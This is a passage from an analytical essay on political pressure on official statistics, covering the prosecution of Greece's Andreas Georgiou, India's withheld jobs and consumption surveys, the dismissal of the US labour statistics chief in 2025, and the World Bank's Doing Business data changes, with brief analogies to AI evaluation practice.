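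The dates do not fit this accusation well. Greece agreed to its first rescue loan in May 2010, three months before Georgiou took office, and the official deficit was already 13.6% of GDP. That was 9.9 percentage points above the original forecast, and he added another 1.8. The accusers could still argue that those 1.8 points were used to justify harsher cuts later, but they would have to show that the companies did not belong in the accounts.

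Eurostat's repeated acceptance of the figures is good evidence that they did belong there. It isn't conclusive, since Eurostat had accepted bad Greek figures before, and the Commission helped to negotiate the terms of the loans. In November 2010, though, Eurostat had stronger powers and had just carried out a detailed check. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025), an opinion article that defends Georgiou, says that Greek governments validated the figures too. They had little reason to do so if a lower number was available.

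Panels of appeal judges declined three times to send him to trial on the charge. The Supreme Court annulled the first two decisions, the second in May 2018, over protests from the American Statistical Association (2018). That September a prosecutor again recommended a trial, this time for false certification, according to in.gr's *Third trial possible for former Hellenic Statistical Authority chief Georgiou* (2018). The judges cleared him for the third time in February 2019.

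### The vote he did not hold

Georgiou was convicted for sending the November 2010 deficit figures to Eurostat without asking ELSTAT's seven-member board for approval, a charge that did not depend on whether the figures were right. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Georgiou v. Greece* (2023) describes the proceedings. In December 2016 a trial court acquitted him of three breaches of duty: keeping a post at the IMF when he joined ELSTAT, failing to convene the board between November 2010 and September 2011, and releasing the deficit figures without its consent. The prosecutor appealed. In August 2017 the appeal court acquitted him of the first two but convicted him of the third, and gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence.

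Georgiou relied on Principle 1.4 of the European Statistics Code of Practice, which gives heads of statistical offices "the sole responsibility" for deciding on methods and on the content and timing of releases. Under the Greek law of 2010, however, "ELSTAT" compiled and published the statistics, and the appeal court took "ELSTAT" to mean the board. It found that he had usurped the board's powers and made himself "a quasi-one-person executive organ". In the court's view, the illegal benefit he had sought was more power as president. Protothema's *Prosecutor says Greece’s former statistics boss is guilty* (2017) quotes a similar complaint from the prosecutor, that Georgiou wanted to turn ELSTAT into "a one man's authority".

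The judges had some grounds for this reading, because the code was formally only a recommendation in 2010. The EU did not make the head's sole responsibility binding law until 2015, so that change could not settle what the Greek statute had meant in 2010.

It is also reasonable to give a board some power. Greece had just been through a scandal over false figures, and a single official can falsify a number more easily than seven people who watch one another. In Argentina, the government took control of the price index by replacing one department head. But a board can supervise without voting on the figures, by requiring the president to explain a method in writing, commissioning an outside review, or publishing its objections next to the result.

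Voting is a bad way to decide the deficit figure itself. Whether a bus company's fares cover half its costs depends on its accounts, not on a four-to-three majority. Some accounting questions do require judgement, but members who know what deficit each answer would produce can choose the answer that gives the deficit they want. They might also compromise on a number that no method had produced. If three members wanted 13.6% and three wanted 15.4%, the seventh could propose 14.5%. A committee that oversees AI tests could likewise pick the result it wanted if it saw the scores before deciding how many attempts a model gets. It would be safer for the evaluators to settle the method beforehand and explain any later change.

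### Strasbourg and the annulment

The Supreme Court rejected Georgiou's appeal in June 2018. He had asked it to refer any doubt about Principle 1.4 to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on the meaning of EU law. The judgment did not mention this request. Georgiou then took his case to the European Court of Human Rights.

The Greek government argued there that the principle was already clear, and that an answer from the EU's court would not have changed the outcome. On 14 March 2023 the Strasbourg judges unanimously found that Greece had violated Georgiou's right to a fair hearing, because a court of last resort must give reasons for refusing such a request. Some of his defenders have overstated the ruling. *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT’s Andreas Georgiou continues*, another opinion article, wrongly states that the court acquitted him and fined Greece. Georgiou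 had asked only for a new hearing, not for money. The judges did not decide who should have final authority over a statistic, but they held that Greece should reopen the case if he requested it.

The government challenged the ruling in June 2023 and dropped the challenge in July, as Amstat News (2023) reported. Georgiou asked for the case to be reopened, and the Supreme Court eventually agreed. At the hearing on 19 September 2025, the court's deputy prosecutor proposed annulling the conviction. The court did so, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026), published on 14 September 2026. The decision came nearly sixteen years after Georgiou sent the figures to Eurostat, and bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) describes it as an acquittal.

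### Protecting the statistician

Legal independence protected the deficit figure. Georgiou published it without the board's permission, Eurostat accepted it, and he served his full five-year term. But the law gave him no defence once prosecutors treated his use of that independence as a crime. The rules discussed so far mostly restrain ministers, while the pressure here came largely through courts and prosecutors, who are supposed to be independent themselves.

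He also faced a separate slander case over a public statement he made as president defending the official figures. Greek courts held him liable for "simple slander", which can cover a true statement if it damages someone's reputation. An appeal court upheld this in 2021, and the Supreme Court annulled the appeal ruling in May 2023. AI evaluators may be more likely than most statisticians to face such cases, since the companies they test can afford long lawsuits.

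Prosecuting a statistician can influence others who never appear in court. The American Statistical Association's *Open letter from the American Statistical Society on Andreas Georgiou’s legal ordeal* quotes the data scientist Katharina Schueller, who warned in 2021 about the incentives for Greek statisticians "now and in the long term". A statistician who finds an error in an unpopular figure can avoid trouble by leaving it uncorrected, and outsiders would probably never find out.

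Complete immunity would go too far, because it would have protected Beatriz Paglieri, whom Argentina's courts convicted for her part in taking over the price index. A narrower law could bar prosecution for professional judgements made in good faith, while leaving officials liable for inventing data or destroying records. It could also oblige the state to pay for the defence of statisticians sued over their official work. Georgiou's supporters had to raise money for his defence, as Social Science Space (2017) reported. Greece could have avoided the dispute over the board even more simply, by stating in the 2010 law that the president decides what ELSTAT publishes.

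## India: a jobs survey withheld before an election

India's government withheld a finished figure from the public, unlike in Greece, where a statistician faced prosecution for publishing a correct one. Official statisticians had completed a survey of unemployment by late 2018, and the commission that oversees such surveys had approved the results. Nobody altered the results, but the government published them only after it had won the general election of April and May 2019.

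The Periodic Labour Force Survey covered July 2017 to June 2018. The National Sample Survey Office (NSSO), part of the statistics ministry, ran the survey to replace its earlier employment surveys, which took place about every five years, most recently in 2011–12. The results would have been the first official evidence on jobs since November 2016, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government abruptly cancelled most of the country's banknotes. DW's *Empty promises for India's youth* (2019) cites a private research firm's estimate that India then lost 1.5 million jobs in four months. The government often replied to criticism about jobs by saying that the bigger problem was a lack of figures.

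### Approved in December, published in May

The National Statistical Commission approved the survey report on 5 December 2018, at a meeting in Kolkata. An official told HuffPost India that the ministry generally puts reports on its website once the commission has approved them. It had not published this one by 28 January 2019, when the commission's acting chairman, P.C. Mohanan, and another member, J.V. Meenakshi, resigned. Their terms were due to run until June 2020, according to Rediff's *2 members of National Statistical Commission quit over jobs data report* (2019), and their departure left the commission with no members from outside the government.

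They had other complaints. In November 2018 the government had published recalculated growth figures for earlier years through NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, without consulting the commission. It had also announced an economic census and a national policy on statistics without asking the commission. *NSC members feel 'sidelined by govt', resign on row over jobs* (2019) reports that the labour ministry was holding back a second jobs survey, for 2016–17, that had all the necessary approvals. "I thought I should not watch silently what was happening," Mohanan said.

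Days later the newspaper Business Standard published the withheld report's main finding, that unemployment had reached 6.1% of the labour force, compared with 2.2% in 2011–12, and was the highest since comparable figures began in 1972–73. NITI Aayog answered that the report was not final and the data were still being processed. Its vice-chairman called the figure "not verified".

The government's own statements in Parliament undermined this defence. According to Scroll, the labour minister said in a written answer in February 2019 that the NSSO had submitted a draft to the commission, "who has approved the same". Separately, a member of Parliament asked whether the government had published the report and, if not, why. The minister replied that it "has not been published" and gave no reason (Ministry of Labour and Employment, *Data on Unemployment*, 2019). He cited 3.7% as the latest available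 unemployment rate, from a different survey for 2015–16.

The chief statistician, Pravin Srivastava, told HuffPost India that publication would take at least another month because his staff had only just entered the December data and were analysing them. But the approved report covered the year to June 2018, so it did not depend on those data.

The ministry published the report on 31 May 2019, nearly six months after the commission approved it and on the day the re-elected government's ministers took up their posts. The unemployment rate was 6.1%, the same as in the leak. It was 7.8% in towns and 5.3% in the countryside, according to The Northeast Today's *Unemployment in India hits 6.1pc, highest in 45 years* (2019).

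### Could anyone compare 6.1% with 2.2%?

Amitabh Kant made the fullest case for the government. He was the head of NITI Aayog, which also made him a member of the commission. In NITI Aayog's *India's Employment Scenario*, he wrote that nobody had shown him the report before the leak, and that Mohanan was the only member at the December meeting. If so, the approval was weak and the commission should have sent the report to every member first, but it could have met again within days.

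Kant also argued that the old and new surveys were not comparable. The NSSO had changed its sampling to select more households with educated members. Educated young Indians are more likely to be unemployed, partly because their families can support them while they look for a suitable job. Statisticians usually correct for this by giving these households less weight in the total, though a new design can still shift the result. Kant also pointed out that the new survey implied a smaller national population than the survey six years earlier, which was plainly wrong. This is a fair reason to doubt the survey's totals, but it matters less for the unemployment rate, which is a ratio, unless the survey missed employed and unemployed people at different rates.

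His complaint about the sample size is weaker. The NSSO had interviewed 55,000 of 160 million rural households. A survey's precision depends mainly on how many people it includes, and hardly at all on their share of a large population. For a simple random sample of 55,000 workers and jobseekers with 6% unemployment, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. Interviewing people in clusters, as the NSSO does, widens the margin, but probably not enough to explain a rise of almost four points.

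Mohanan and a co-author replied that the surveys were comparable, according to Scroll's *Jobs report comparable to 2011-’12, NITI Aayog CEO not a statistician*. On the day of publication, Srivastava said the two might not be strictly comparable, BloombergQuint reported. Readers therefore had some reason to doubt that unemployment was at a 45-year high, but less reason to doubt that it was about 6% in 2017–18. The government had no good reason to withhold the estimate. It could have published the report in December with the warning Srivastava gave in May.

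### The discarded consumption survey

From July 2017 to June 2018, the NSSO also surveyed household spending. In November 2019 the press obtained the results, which showed the first fall in monthly spending per person since the 1970s. The statistics ministry denied that it had withheld the survey because of "adverse findings", according to Scroll's *Consumer expenditure survey withheld because of data quality problems, claims Centre*. It called the leaked report a draft, a defence it had used before, as The Hindu noted. On 15 November the ministry announced that it would never release the results.

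The ministry explained its decision in a written answer to the upper house of Parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2019). It said the survey's figures differed from administrative records on both the level of spending and the direction of change. An expert committee had recommended better methods and closer attention to data quality. Another committee had advised against using 2017–18 as the new base year for national income figures, according to Madhyamam's *Centre junks consumer survey due to data quality issues*.

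The concern about quality was plausible. Indian household surveys have long recorded much less consumption than the national accounts, and rich households often refuse to take part. If refusals had become more common since 2011–12, the survey could have shown a fall in spending that did not happen.

This would justify a prominent warning, or even a decision not to use the figures for official poverty estimates. It does not justify keeping everything secret, which destroys the survey's value. By the ministry's own account, the experts recommended improvements, and the ministry decided against release. A survey also should not be rejected just because it disagrees with administrative records, since one purpose of a survey is to check them. The ministry would have been more convincing if it had set a quality standard before anyone saw the results, or had published the data so that independent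 economists could look for the fault. India had done something similar a few years earlier, when the government published the 2009–10 consumption survey even though a drought had made that year unusual, and ran another in 2011–12.

The decision left India with no published consumption survey for any year between 2011–12 and 2022–23, although it normally runs one every five years. Officials told the Rajya Sabha (2024) that the 2017–18 results would stay unpublished and that two new surveys were under way for 2022–24. Statisticians also use these surveys to decide how much each product counts in the consumer price index, so the gap made it harder to keep the inflation rate up to date.

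China both suspended a statistic and changed its definition. On 15 August 2023 its National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 in towns and cities, which had reached a record 21.3% in June, saying it needed to improve the survey. The rate returned in January 2024 at 14.9%, now without students, whose main task, the bureau argued, is to study. There is a case for publishing such a rate, since a graduate without work is in more trouble than a student who wants a weekend job. But the usual international definition counts students as unemployed if they are looking for work and available to start. The bureau also stopped the old series before the new one was ready and did not publish the two side by side, so nobody could tell how much of the fall came from the definition. A statistician with a real reason to change the method can announce it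 in advance, run both versions for a while and recalculate earlier months. The bureau did publish a rise to 18.8% in August 2024 under the new definition, so the change was not simply a way to produce good news.

### Withholding and falsifying

It is easier for a government to withhold a number that the proper method produced than to publish one that it knows the method did not produce. To falsify statistics in Argentina, officials had to replace the head of the prices department, hide their method and produce false figures every month for years. In India, the ministry only had to leave the survey report unpublished, and could describe this as a delay.

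Outsiders also find it harder to prove anything when a report is withheld, because they have no published figures to check. The 2026 halt on US AI evaluation reports creates the same problem. In Argentina, Cavallo could compare the official inflation rate with supermarket prices because the government kept publishing the rate. A release calendar would at least show that a report was late, but only convention determined when the Indian jobs report was due.

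However, withholding a figure does less lasting damage than altering it. The 6.1% unemployment figure was intact when the ministry finally released it, whereas Argentina had to build a new price index. A leak can also correct withholding, if someone inside is willing to take the risk and readers believe the document is genuine.

The harm grows if a government withholds results selectively. Suppose four surveys put unemployment at 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%, and a minister releases only the two lowest. Both published figures are genuine, but they average 4.5%, while all four average 5.5%. People who suspect such selection will also start to doubt good news that is true.

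### Approval without the power to publish

The commission appeared to have strong formal authority over NSSO reports. In 2006 it had taken over the functions of the NSSO's former governing council, including overseeing the release of survey reports. Mohanan told IndiaSpend, in *How India Can Make Official Statistics Credible*, that no agency other than the commission had any role in approving them.

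But the commission had no statutory basis. In 2001, an expert review had recommended a permanent statutory body and suggested starting with a government order. The government issued that order in June 2005, and many people expected a law within a year, according to IndiaSpend's *A Strong And Effective Technical Apex Body Alone Can Control Statistical Operations*. Parliament has never passed one. According to the Standing Committee on Finance's *Performance Review of National Statistical Commission (NSC)* (2025), the commission can set standards, audit statistics and advise ministries, but for most of this it relies on the government to act on its recommendations.

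The ministry also controlled the means of publication. The chief statistician serves as secretary of the commission, but he is also the ministry's most senior civil servant and head of the national statistical office. He therefore had to carry out the commission's decisions while answering to a minister who might dislike them. The government nominates the chairman and the four outside members, who all work part-time. The commission spent 7 million rupees, about $85,000, in 2023–24. When the ministry ignored its approval, the commission had no law to invoke, so its members could only protest or leave.

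### What had changed by 2026

Indian jobs figures now come out much faster. The statistics ministry changed the labour force survey's methods in January 2025 and now publishes a bulletin from it every month. It releases quarterly reports within 45 days and annual reports within 90 (MoSPI 2026). Monthly figures are also harder to withhold without anyone noticing.

The commission also tightened its own procedure in 2021–22. Staff must now send each NSSO report to all members, give them three days to comment, and release it immediately if it needs no further changes. This rule would have answered Kant's complaint that he had not seen the jobs report, and it would have left less room for an open-ended delay. Since 2024, though, a steering committee has approved survey results for release. The commission's chairman leads it, but it includes officials from the statistics and finance ministries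 and NITI Aayog, who can therefore see and question results before the public does.

None of these arrangements has the force of law. In 2019 the ministry drafted a bill that would have given the commission a full-time chairman, its own secretariat and its own fund, but it later told Parliament it was not considering any such proposal. The Standing Committee on Finance, a cross-party group of legislators, called for full statutory backing in December 2025. It repeated the call in August 2026 and rejected the ministry's reply as unconvincing, according to Business Standard's *Panel reiterates recommendation to examine statutory status for NSC* (2026). Saurabh Garg, secretary of both the ministry and the commission, had said in June that he saw no "immediate requirement for making any changes".

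A statute would help only if it contained the right powers. Members of Parliament fear that a separate bill for the Indian Statistical Institute, a research and teaching body, would reduce its autonomy, according to The Pioneer's *Several MPs raise concerns over Indian Statistical Institute Bill* (2026). The 2019 draft bill for the commission, as the ministry summarised it for legislators, dealt mostly with advice, standards and audits. To prevent a repeat of the jobs survey case, a law would have to let the commission publish an approved report itself and require it to do so by a set date.

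## United States: the dismissal of the labour statistics chief, 2025

Unlike India's statistics ministry in 2019, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announces the date of its jobs report in advance. On the morning of 1 August 2025, it published a report on schedule showing weak job growth. Hours later, President Trump dismissed the agency's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and alleged that the numbers were "rigged".

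The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported in *The Employment Situation* (2025) that employers added 73,000 jobs in July. Economists had forecast 115,000, according to CBS News' *Employers added 73,000 jobs in July, falling short of forecasts*. More surprisingly, BLS cut its estimates of job growth from 144,000 to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June. The combined reduction of 258,000 was the largest since the pandemic, according to Bloomberg's *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data* (2025).

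### How a payroll estimate changes

Every month BLS asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that included the 12th. It collects answers for 10 to 16 days, calculates a first estimate and usually publishes it on the first Friday of the next month. Late answers keep arriving, so BLS publishes second and third estimates over the following two months. In 2024, on average, 60.4% of participating employers answered in time for the first estimate, 89% for the second and 90.9% for the third, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025).

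BLS estimates the figures for employers that have not yet answered, as Congress's Joint Economic Committee explains. Suppose there are 100 employers of equal size. Sixty answer on time, and each has added one worker. If BLS assumes that the other forty did the same, it reports 100 new jobs. Thirty more then answer, and each has lost one worker. The ninety employers have now gained a net 30 workers, which scales up to 33 for all 100. The estimate has fallen by two-thirds, although no employer has changed its answer.

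Seasonal adjustment also changes the figures. Ski resorts hire in winter and schools shed staff in summer, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) removes the usual seasonal pattern to make months comparable. It recalculates that pattern as new data arrive, which changes the figures for earlier months. In December 2024, for example, BLS raised job growth for September and October by a combined 56,000. According to BLS slides, half of that revision came from late answers and half from seasonal adjustment.

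Government employers often respond late to the survey, and the Congressional Research Service found that they accounted for nearly half of the 2025 correction to the May and June figures, mostly in state and local education. The correction was large, but BLS had announced bigger ones 27 times since 1985. Since 2003, the third estimate for a month has differed from the first by 51,000 jobs on average, and upward revisions have slightly outweighed downward ones.

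The monthly figures are also imprecise, because BLS surveys only a sample of employers. It treats a monthly change of less than about 136,000 jobs as statistically indistinguishable from no change. The July figure of 73,000 was well below that threshold, and the earlier figures for May and June were only just above it.

### Was the correction evidence of rigging?

On 1 August, Trump wrote that McEntarfer had "faked the Jobs Numbers before the Election" to help Kamala Harris, his opponent in 2024, and that BLS had rigged the new figures to make him and the Republicans look bad. As evidence for the first accusation, he pointed out that BLS had overstated employment by about 818,000 in March 2024, and by another 112,000 in August and September of that year. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation.

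The timing of the corrections undermines the accusation about the election. BLS published both before the vote, the first in August 2024 and the second on 1 November, four days before polling day. Someone who had inflated the figures to help Harris would have waited until after the vote to publish them. The August correction of 818,000 jobs was also a preliminary estimate, which BLS later reduced to 589,000.

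The accusation about 2025 has a similar problem. For several weeks BLS had been publishing healthy figures for May and June, which suited the President. To damage him, a dishonest commissioner would have had to publish good news first and withdraw it later. This is possible, since a sudden correction attracts more attention than months of dull figures. But later figures also supported the correction. In February 2026, six months after McEntarfer had left, BLS reported in *The Employment Situation* (2026) a gain of 13,000 jobs for May and a loss of 20,000 for June. Both figures were lower than those published before her dismissal.

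A large correction mainly shows that the first estimate rested on incomplete information. Unlike Argentina's statistics office, BLS explained the correction in the report, and it publishes a table of every revision since 1979. Revisions that nearly always went in one direction would be more suspicious, and so would a sudden stop in revisions. AI evaluators may also have to change a published score substantially, for instance after giving a model better tools. They could defend the change more easily if they had labelled the first score preliminary and said when they would update it.

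### "Unless sooner removed"

McEntarfer was about nineteen months into a four-year term when Trump dismissed her. She had taken office in January 2024 after 86 senators voted to confirm her, including JD Vance, later Trump's vice-president, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. Under the U.S. Code's *Commissioner; appointment and tenure of office; compensation*, the President appoints the commissioner, with the Senate's consent, who serves four years "unless sooner removed".

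Those three words make the term a weak protection. The section lists no grounds for removal and does not require the President to give a reason, so the dismissal was probably lawful even though the allegation behind it was baseless. If it had listed grounds, as the European code requires, the President would have had to show that McEntarfer had faked something, and a court could have examined the evidence. The Trust Regulation had been in effect for eight months, but it protects the agency's control over its methods and releases, not the commissioner's job.

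Career economists and survey staff produce the jobs numbers. Heidi Shierholz, president of the Economic Policy Institute, called it "preposterous" to think that the commissioner personally produced them. A commissioner who wanted to change the result would need the help or silence of many staff. A dismissal can still affect the figures indirectly, by letting the President choose a more compliant successor. The administration had already disbanded advisory boards of outside experts who helped BLS and the Commerce Department with their data.

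### An estimate of $25 for every $1

Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate the economic value of the trust that the dismissal damaged. They started with the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, which is based on the share of newspaper articles that contain terms related to uncertainty about economic policy. The index averaged 251.2 in the week of 25–31 July and 378.0 in the week of 1–7 August, a rise of 126.8 points, or about 50%. They compared seven-day periods because newspapers publish different amounts on different days of the week, and because a longer window would have included disputes over tariffs and the Federal Reserve.

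Two other events on 1 August could have raised the index: the jobs correction itself, and Adriana Kugler's announcement that she was resigning from the Federal Reserve's board. To remove the effect of the correction, the economists looked at how the index had moved around jobs reports since 1985. They estimated this relationship:

change in ln(index) = −0.25 + 0.023 × ln(size of the correction in jobs)

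For a correction of 258,000, this predicts a rise of just under 4%. Subtracting it left 118.4 points.

They then used news searches to decide how much of the remainder to attribute to the dismissal. Of 253 articles from that week that mentioned "uncertainty", 47 (18.6%) also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS, and they used this share for their main estimate. For an upper bound, they compared the 400 articles that named McEntarfer with the 168 that named Kugler, which gave a share of 70.4%.

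The last step converts uncertainty into lost output. An earlier study by Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis had estimated that a 90-point rise in the monthly index reduces industrial production by 1.1% and employment by 0.35%. Bloom and colleagues scaled those effects down to a smaller rise that lasted one week out of a month. For output, the main estimate is:

(22.0 ÷ 90) × 1.1% × $31,098 billion × (12 ÷ 52) = $19.3 billion

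The $31,098 billion is annual US GDP.

| | Main estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the index after removing the effect of the correction | 118.4 points | 118.4 points |
| Share attributed to the dismissal | 18.6% | 70.4% |
| Rise attributed to the dismissal | 22.0 points | 83.4 points |
| Lost output | $19.3 billion | $73.2 billion |
| Lost jobs | 31,000 | 119,000 |

BLS had a budget of $704 million that year. Bloom and colleagues rounded the loss to $20 billion and concluded that damage to trust had cost the country about $25 for every dollar spent on the agency.

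This figure could easily be several times too high. The index measures newspaper coverage, and the dismissal was front-page news, so some of the rise may reflect coverage of the dismissal rather than a change in firms' plans. The 47 articles also include any that mentioned BLS because of the weak jobs figures and did not mention McEntarfer. An article can also mention both BLS and uncertainty without attributing one to the other.

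The conversion to output is weaker still. It relies on a statistical model of how uncertainty and the economy moved together in the past, and uncertainty often rises because the economy is already in trouble. The economists also applied the drop in industrial production to the whole of GDP, although factories, mines and utilities produce only a small part of GDP and their output swings more than that of most other industries. If output fell only by the same percentage as employment, the loss would be about $6 billion, or $9 per budget dollar. The economists also multiplied by a full year's GDP, which assumes that a week of extra uncertainty depresses output for a year.

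Bloom and colleagues consider their estimate conservative. The public lost only a little of its trust in BLS, so they reason that the full value of that trust must be much larger. They also argue that the harm may last, because a firm that drops a research project or training programme in an uncertain month may never return to it. Other firms, though, may have just invested a few weeks later. Erica Groshen, one of the economists, ran BLS from 2013 to 2017, and McEntarfer commented on a draft. Neither fact makes the arithmetic wrong, but both are reasons for people with no connection to the agency to replicate the estimate.

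If the $19.3 billion figure is right, it suggests that a government can do far more economic damage by attacking a statistical agency than it could save by cutting the agency's funding. It doesn't follow that giving BLS another dollar would return $25, because the ratio compares the cost of one dismissal with a year's budget.

### Fair complaints about BLS

BLS had problems before the dismissal. About 58% of the employers it selected for the payroll survey took part before 2020, but only 43% did in 2024. Economists told Bloomberg that low response rates had contributed to the May and June correction. The Congressional Research Service disagrees, and its explanation is more convincing. Monthly corrections come from employers that take part but answer late, because an employer that never answers cannot change the estimate two months later. Still, the share of participants who answer in time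 for the first estimate has been falling since 2015, so BLS has to guess more when it makes that estimate.

Missing employers matter more for the annual correction. Each year, BLS compares its March estimate with a nearly complete count of jobs from employers' unemployment insurance tax filings. The estimate was 589,000 jobs too high for March 2024 and 898,000 too high for March 2025. The second error was about 0.5% of all jobs, compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous ten years. The new figures lowered estimated job growth for all of 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

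Two large errors in the same direction suggest a bias, and Directive 3 requires agencies to correct persistent bias. One possible source is the model BLS uses to account for firms that have closed or are too new to be in the survey. It projects past patterns forward, so it can be inaccurate when the economy changes quickly. In February 2026, BLS started adjusting the model monthly with current survey answers, a method it had already used for part of 2024.

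The agency also had trouble treating its users equally. In 2024, besides the early release of inflation data in May and the employment data that staff gave to callers in August, an employee emailed a group addressed as "super users" about a measure of rents. According to *Housing inflation data mystery deepens as government says email to ‘super users’* (Saraiva and Curran, 2024), BLS said that it kept no such list, that the employee had been replying to several enquiries and that the email was "a mistake". Rents are a large part of the inflation rate, so extra information about them can be valuable to traders.

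A team of experts reviewed the three incidents that November. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Team of Experts Report* (2024) concluded that none involved the accuracy or integrity of the data, only the timing of releases and the way staff dealt with enquiries. The team did not formally investigate the incidents, but the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General later audited the agency's response. These lapses gave a president better grounds for criticising the commissioner than the jobs correction did.

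### A new commissioner and a smaller agency

William Wiatrowski, the deputy commissioner, was acting head of BLS for a year. Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the agency, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. He then chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Senators voted on dozens of nominees at once, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of what they thought of him.

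Private economists welcomed the choice of Matsumoto, and Groshen praised him for having no history of political writing. At his hearing, he promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that BLS would announce it in advance along with the supporting research. If he keeps that promise, outsiders will be able to check his decisions, but the President can still remove him as easily as he removed McEntarfer.

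Matsumoto took over a weakened agency. Mutikani reports that BLS had been underfunded for years under both parties before it lost many experienced economists and statisticians to layoffs and resignations in 2025. By one estimate, more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and most of the jobs it has advertised are entry-level. In 2025 it collected fewer prices for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. For the first time in its history, it also published no unemployment rate for a month, October 2025, because a 43-day government shutdown had prevented the survey. Heckman (2026) reports in *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny* that Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees labour policy, pressed in August 2026 for a hearing on staff losses and vacant leadership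 posts at the statistical agencies.

More of the remaining staff could lose their job security. The administration plans to reclassify an estimated 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Unions say this would make them easier to replace with loyalists. Groshen fears the plan will include statisticians, who do not make policy but produce figures that influence it.

### Did the figures change?

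BLS kept publishing bad news after McEntarfer's dismissal. In September 2025, Newsday reported, it announced a preliminary estimate that it had overstated March 2025 employment by 911,000. It also reported job losses in several months and, in 2026, a jump in inflation. A few hours before the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, it made the largest downward corrections to two earlier months' job figures since those of August 2025, and the President did not fire anyone in response.

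Unwelcome figures are reassuring, but they don't prove that nobody improved them, since the true figures might have been worse. Tax records are a stronger test because they come from filings that employers make to the states. If someone had been adding jobs to the monthly figures since August 2025, the survey would have drifted above the tax count. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026) reports that the preliminary comparison for March 2026, published that August, found a gap of only 79,000 jobs, or fewer than 7,000 a month over the year. The comparison also covers May and June 2025, so it supports the low figures that angered Trump, although it can't confirm them month by month.

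This test would miss some kinds of manipulation. Adding 20,000 jobs a month would come to 240,000 in a year, which is less than the average error of the previous decade, and an honest error in the other direction could hide it. The annual total also wouldn't show whether someone had moved jobs from one month to another, perhaps to produce a good report before an election. To detect this, outsiders would have to compare first estimates with private payroll records, or check whether those estimates had started to be revised down more often than up, which takes years of data. BLS also compiles the tax count itself, though it would be hard to falsify that without state officials noticing.

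The dismissal could also have made BLS staff more reluctant to publish embarrassing corrections, as the prosecution in Greece may have done. But BLS published the 911,000 estimate less than six weeks after the dismissal, when its staff had most reason to be afraid.

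## The World Bank's Doing Business rankings: pressure from the governments being rated

In the earlier cases, governments interfered with their own agencies' statistics. The World Bank, which lends to governments for development, instead faced pressure from governments that it was rating and that also owned it. From 2003 to 2019 it published Doing Business, an annual report that came to rank countries by how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized company. In August 2020 the World Bank (2020) announced that it had found irregular data changes in two editions, and it ended the series a year later.

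### How a country got its rank

The World Bank's *Doing Business 2018* (2018) ranked 190 economies on ten topics, such as starting a company, getting credit and paying taxes. To make countries comparable, staff asked how the rules would treat a standard company in the largest city, or in the two largest cities if a country had more than 100 million people. According to the World Bank, the four main sources of information were the rated governments, the laws, outside experts such as lawyers, and the Bank's regional staff.

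Staff converted each answer into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 stood for the best performance recorded anywhere. For the time it took to start a company, half a day scored 100 and 100 days scored 0:

score = 100 × (100 − days) ÷ (100 − 0.5)

A country where it took 20 days therefore scored about 80. Staff combined the scores within each topic, averaged the ten topics and ranked countries by the result.

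The Bank wanted the ranking to push governments into reform, and it did, but governments that cared this much about their rank also had a reason to lobby the people who calculated it. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, wrote in the 2018 edition that she had heard the leaders of India and Russia discuss how important it was to improve their rankings. More than 60 economies had set up reform committees that used the scores. Botswana had a cabinet sub-committee devoted to raising its performance, according to Mmegi's *World Bank admits Doing Business errors, suspends report*.

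Member governments had influence over the Bank because they held its shares and supplied its capital. China was the third-largest shareholder, after the United States and Japan, as CFO noted. Some governments also paid the Bank for advice, including on how to improve the rules that Doing Business scored.

### How China stayed in 78th place

In January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had changed the data and why. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) is based on about 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews.

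Chinese officials had complained since May 2017 that their 78th place did not reflect their reforms. The Bank was then negotiating a capital increase, and Georgieva told the investigators that the Bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if the capital campaign had missed its goals. On 11 October the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, received the final rankings for the next edition, which put China 85th. The senior director of the research department explained that China had improved, but countries ranked close to it had improved more.

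The ranking's managers approved the report for printing on 16 October. The next day, Kim's aides told them to recalculate China's score with data from Hong Kong, which ranked fifth as a separate economy. This would have lifted China to 70th. Georgieva took over on 18 October and ruled out including Hong Kong for political reasons. One manager then suggested using only the higher-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai instead of their weighted average. But this change would also have raised other countries' scores, and the senior director recommended publishing the real numbers with an explanation.

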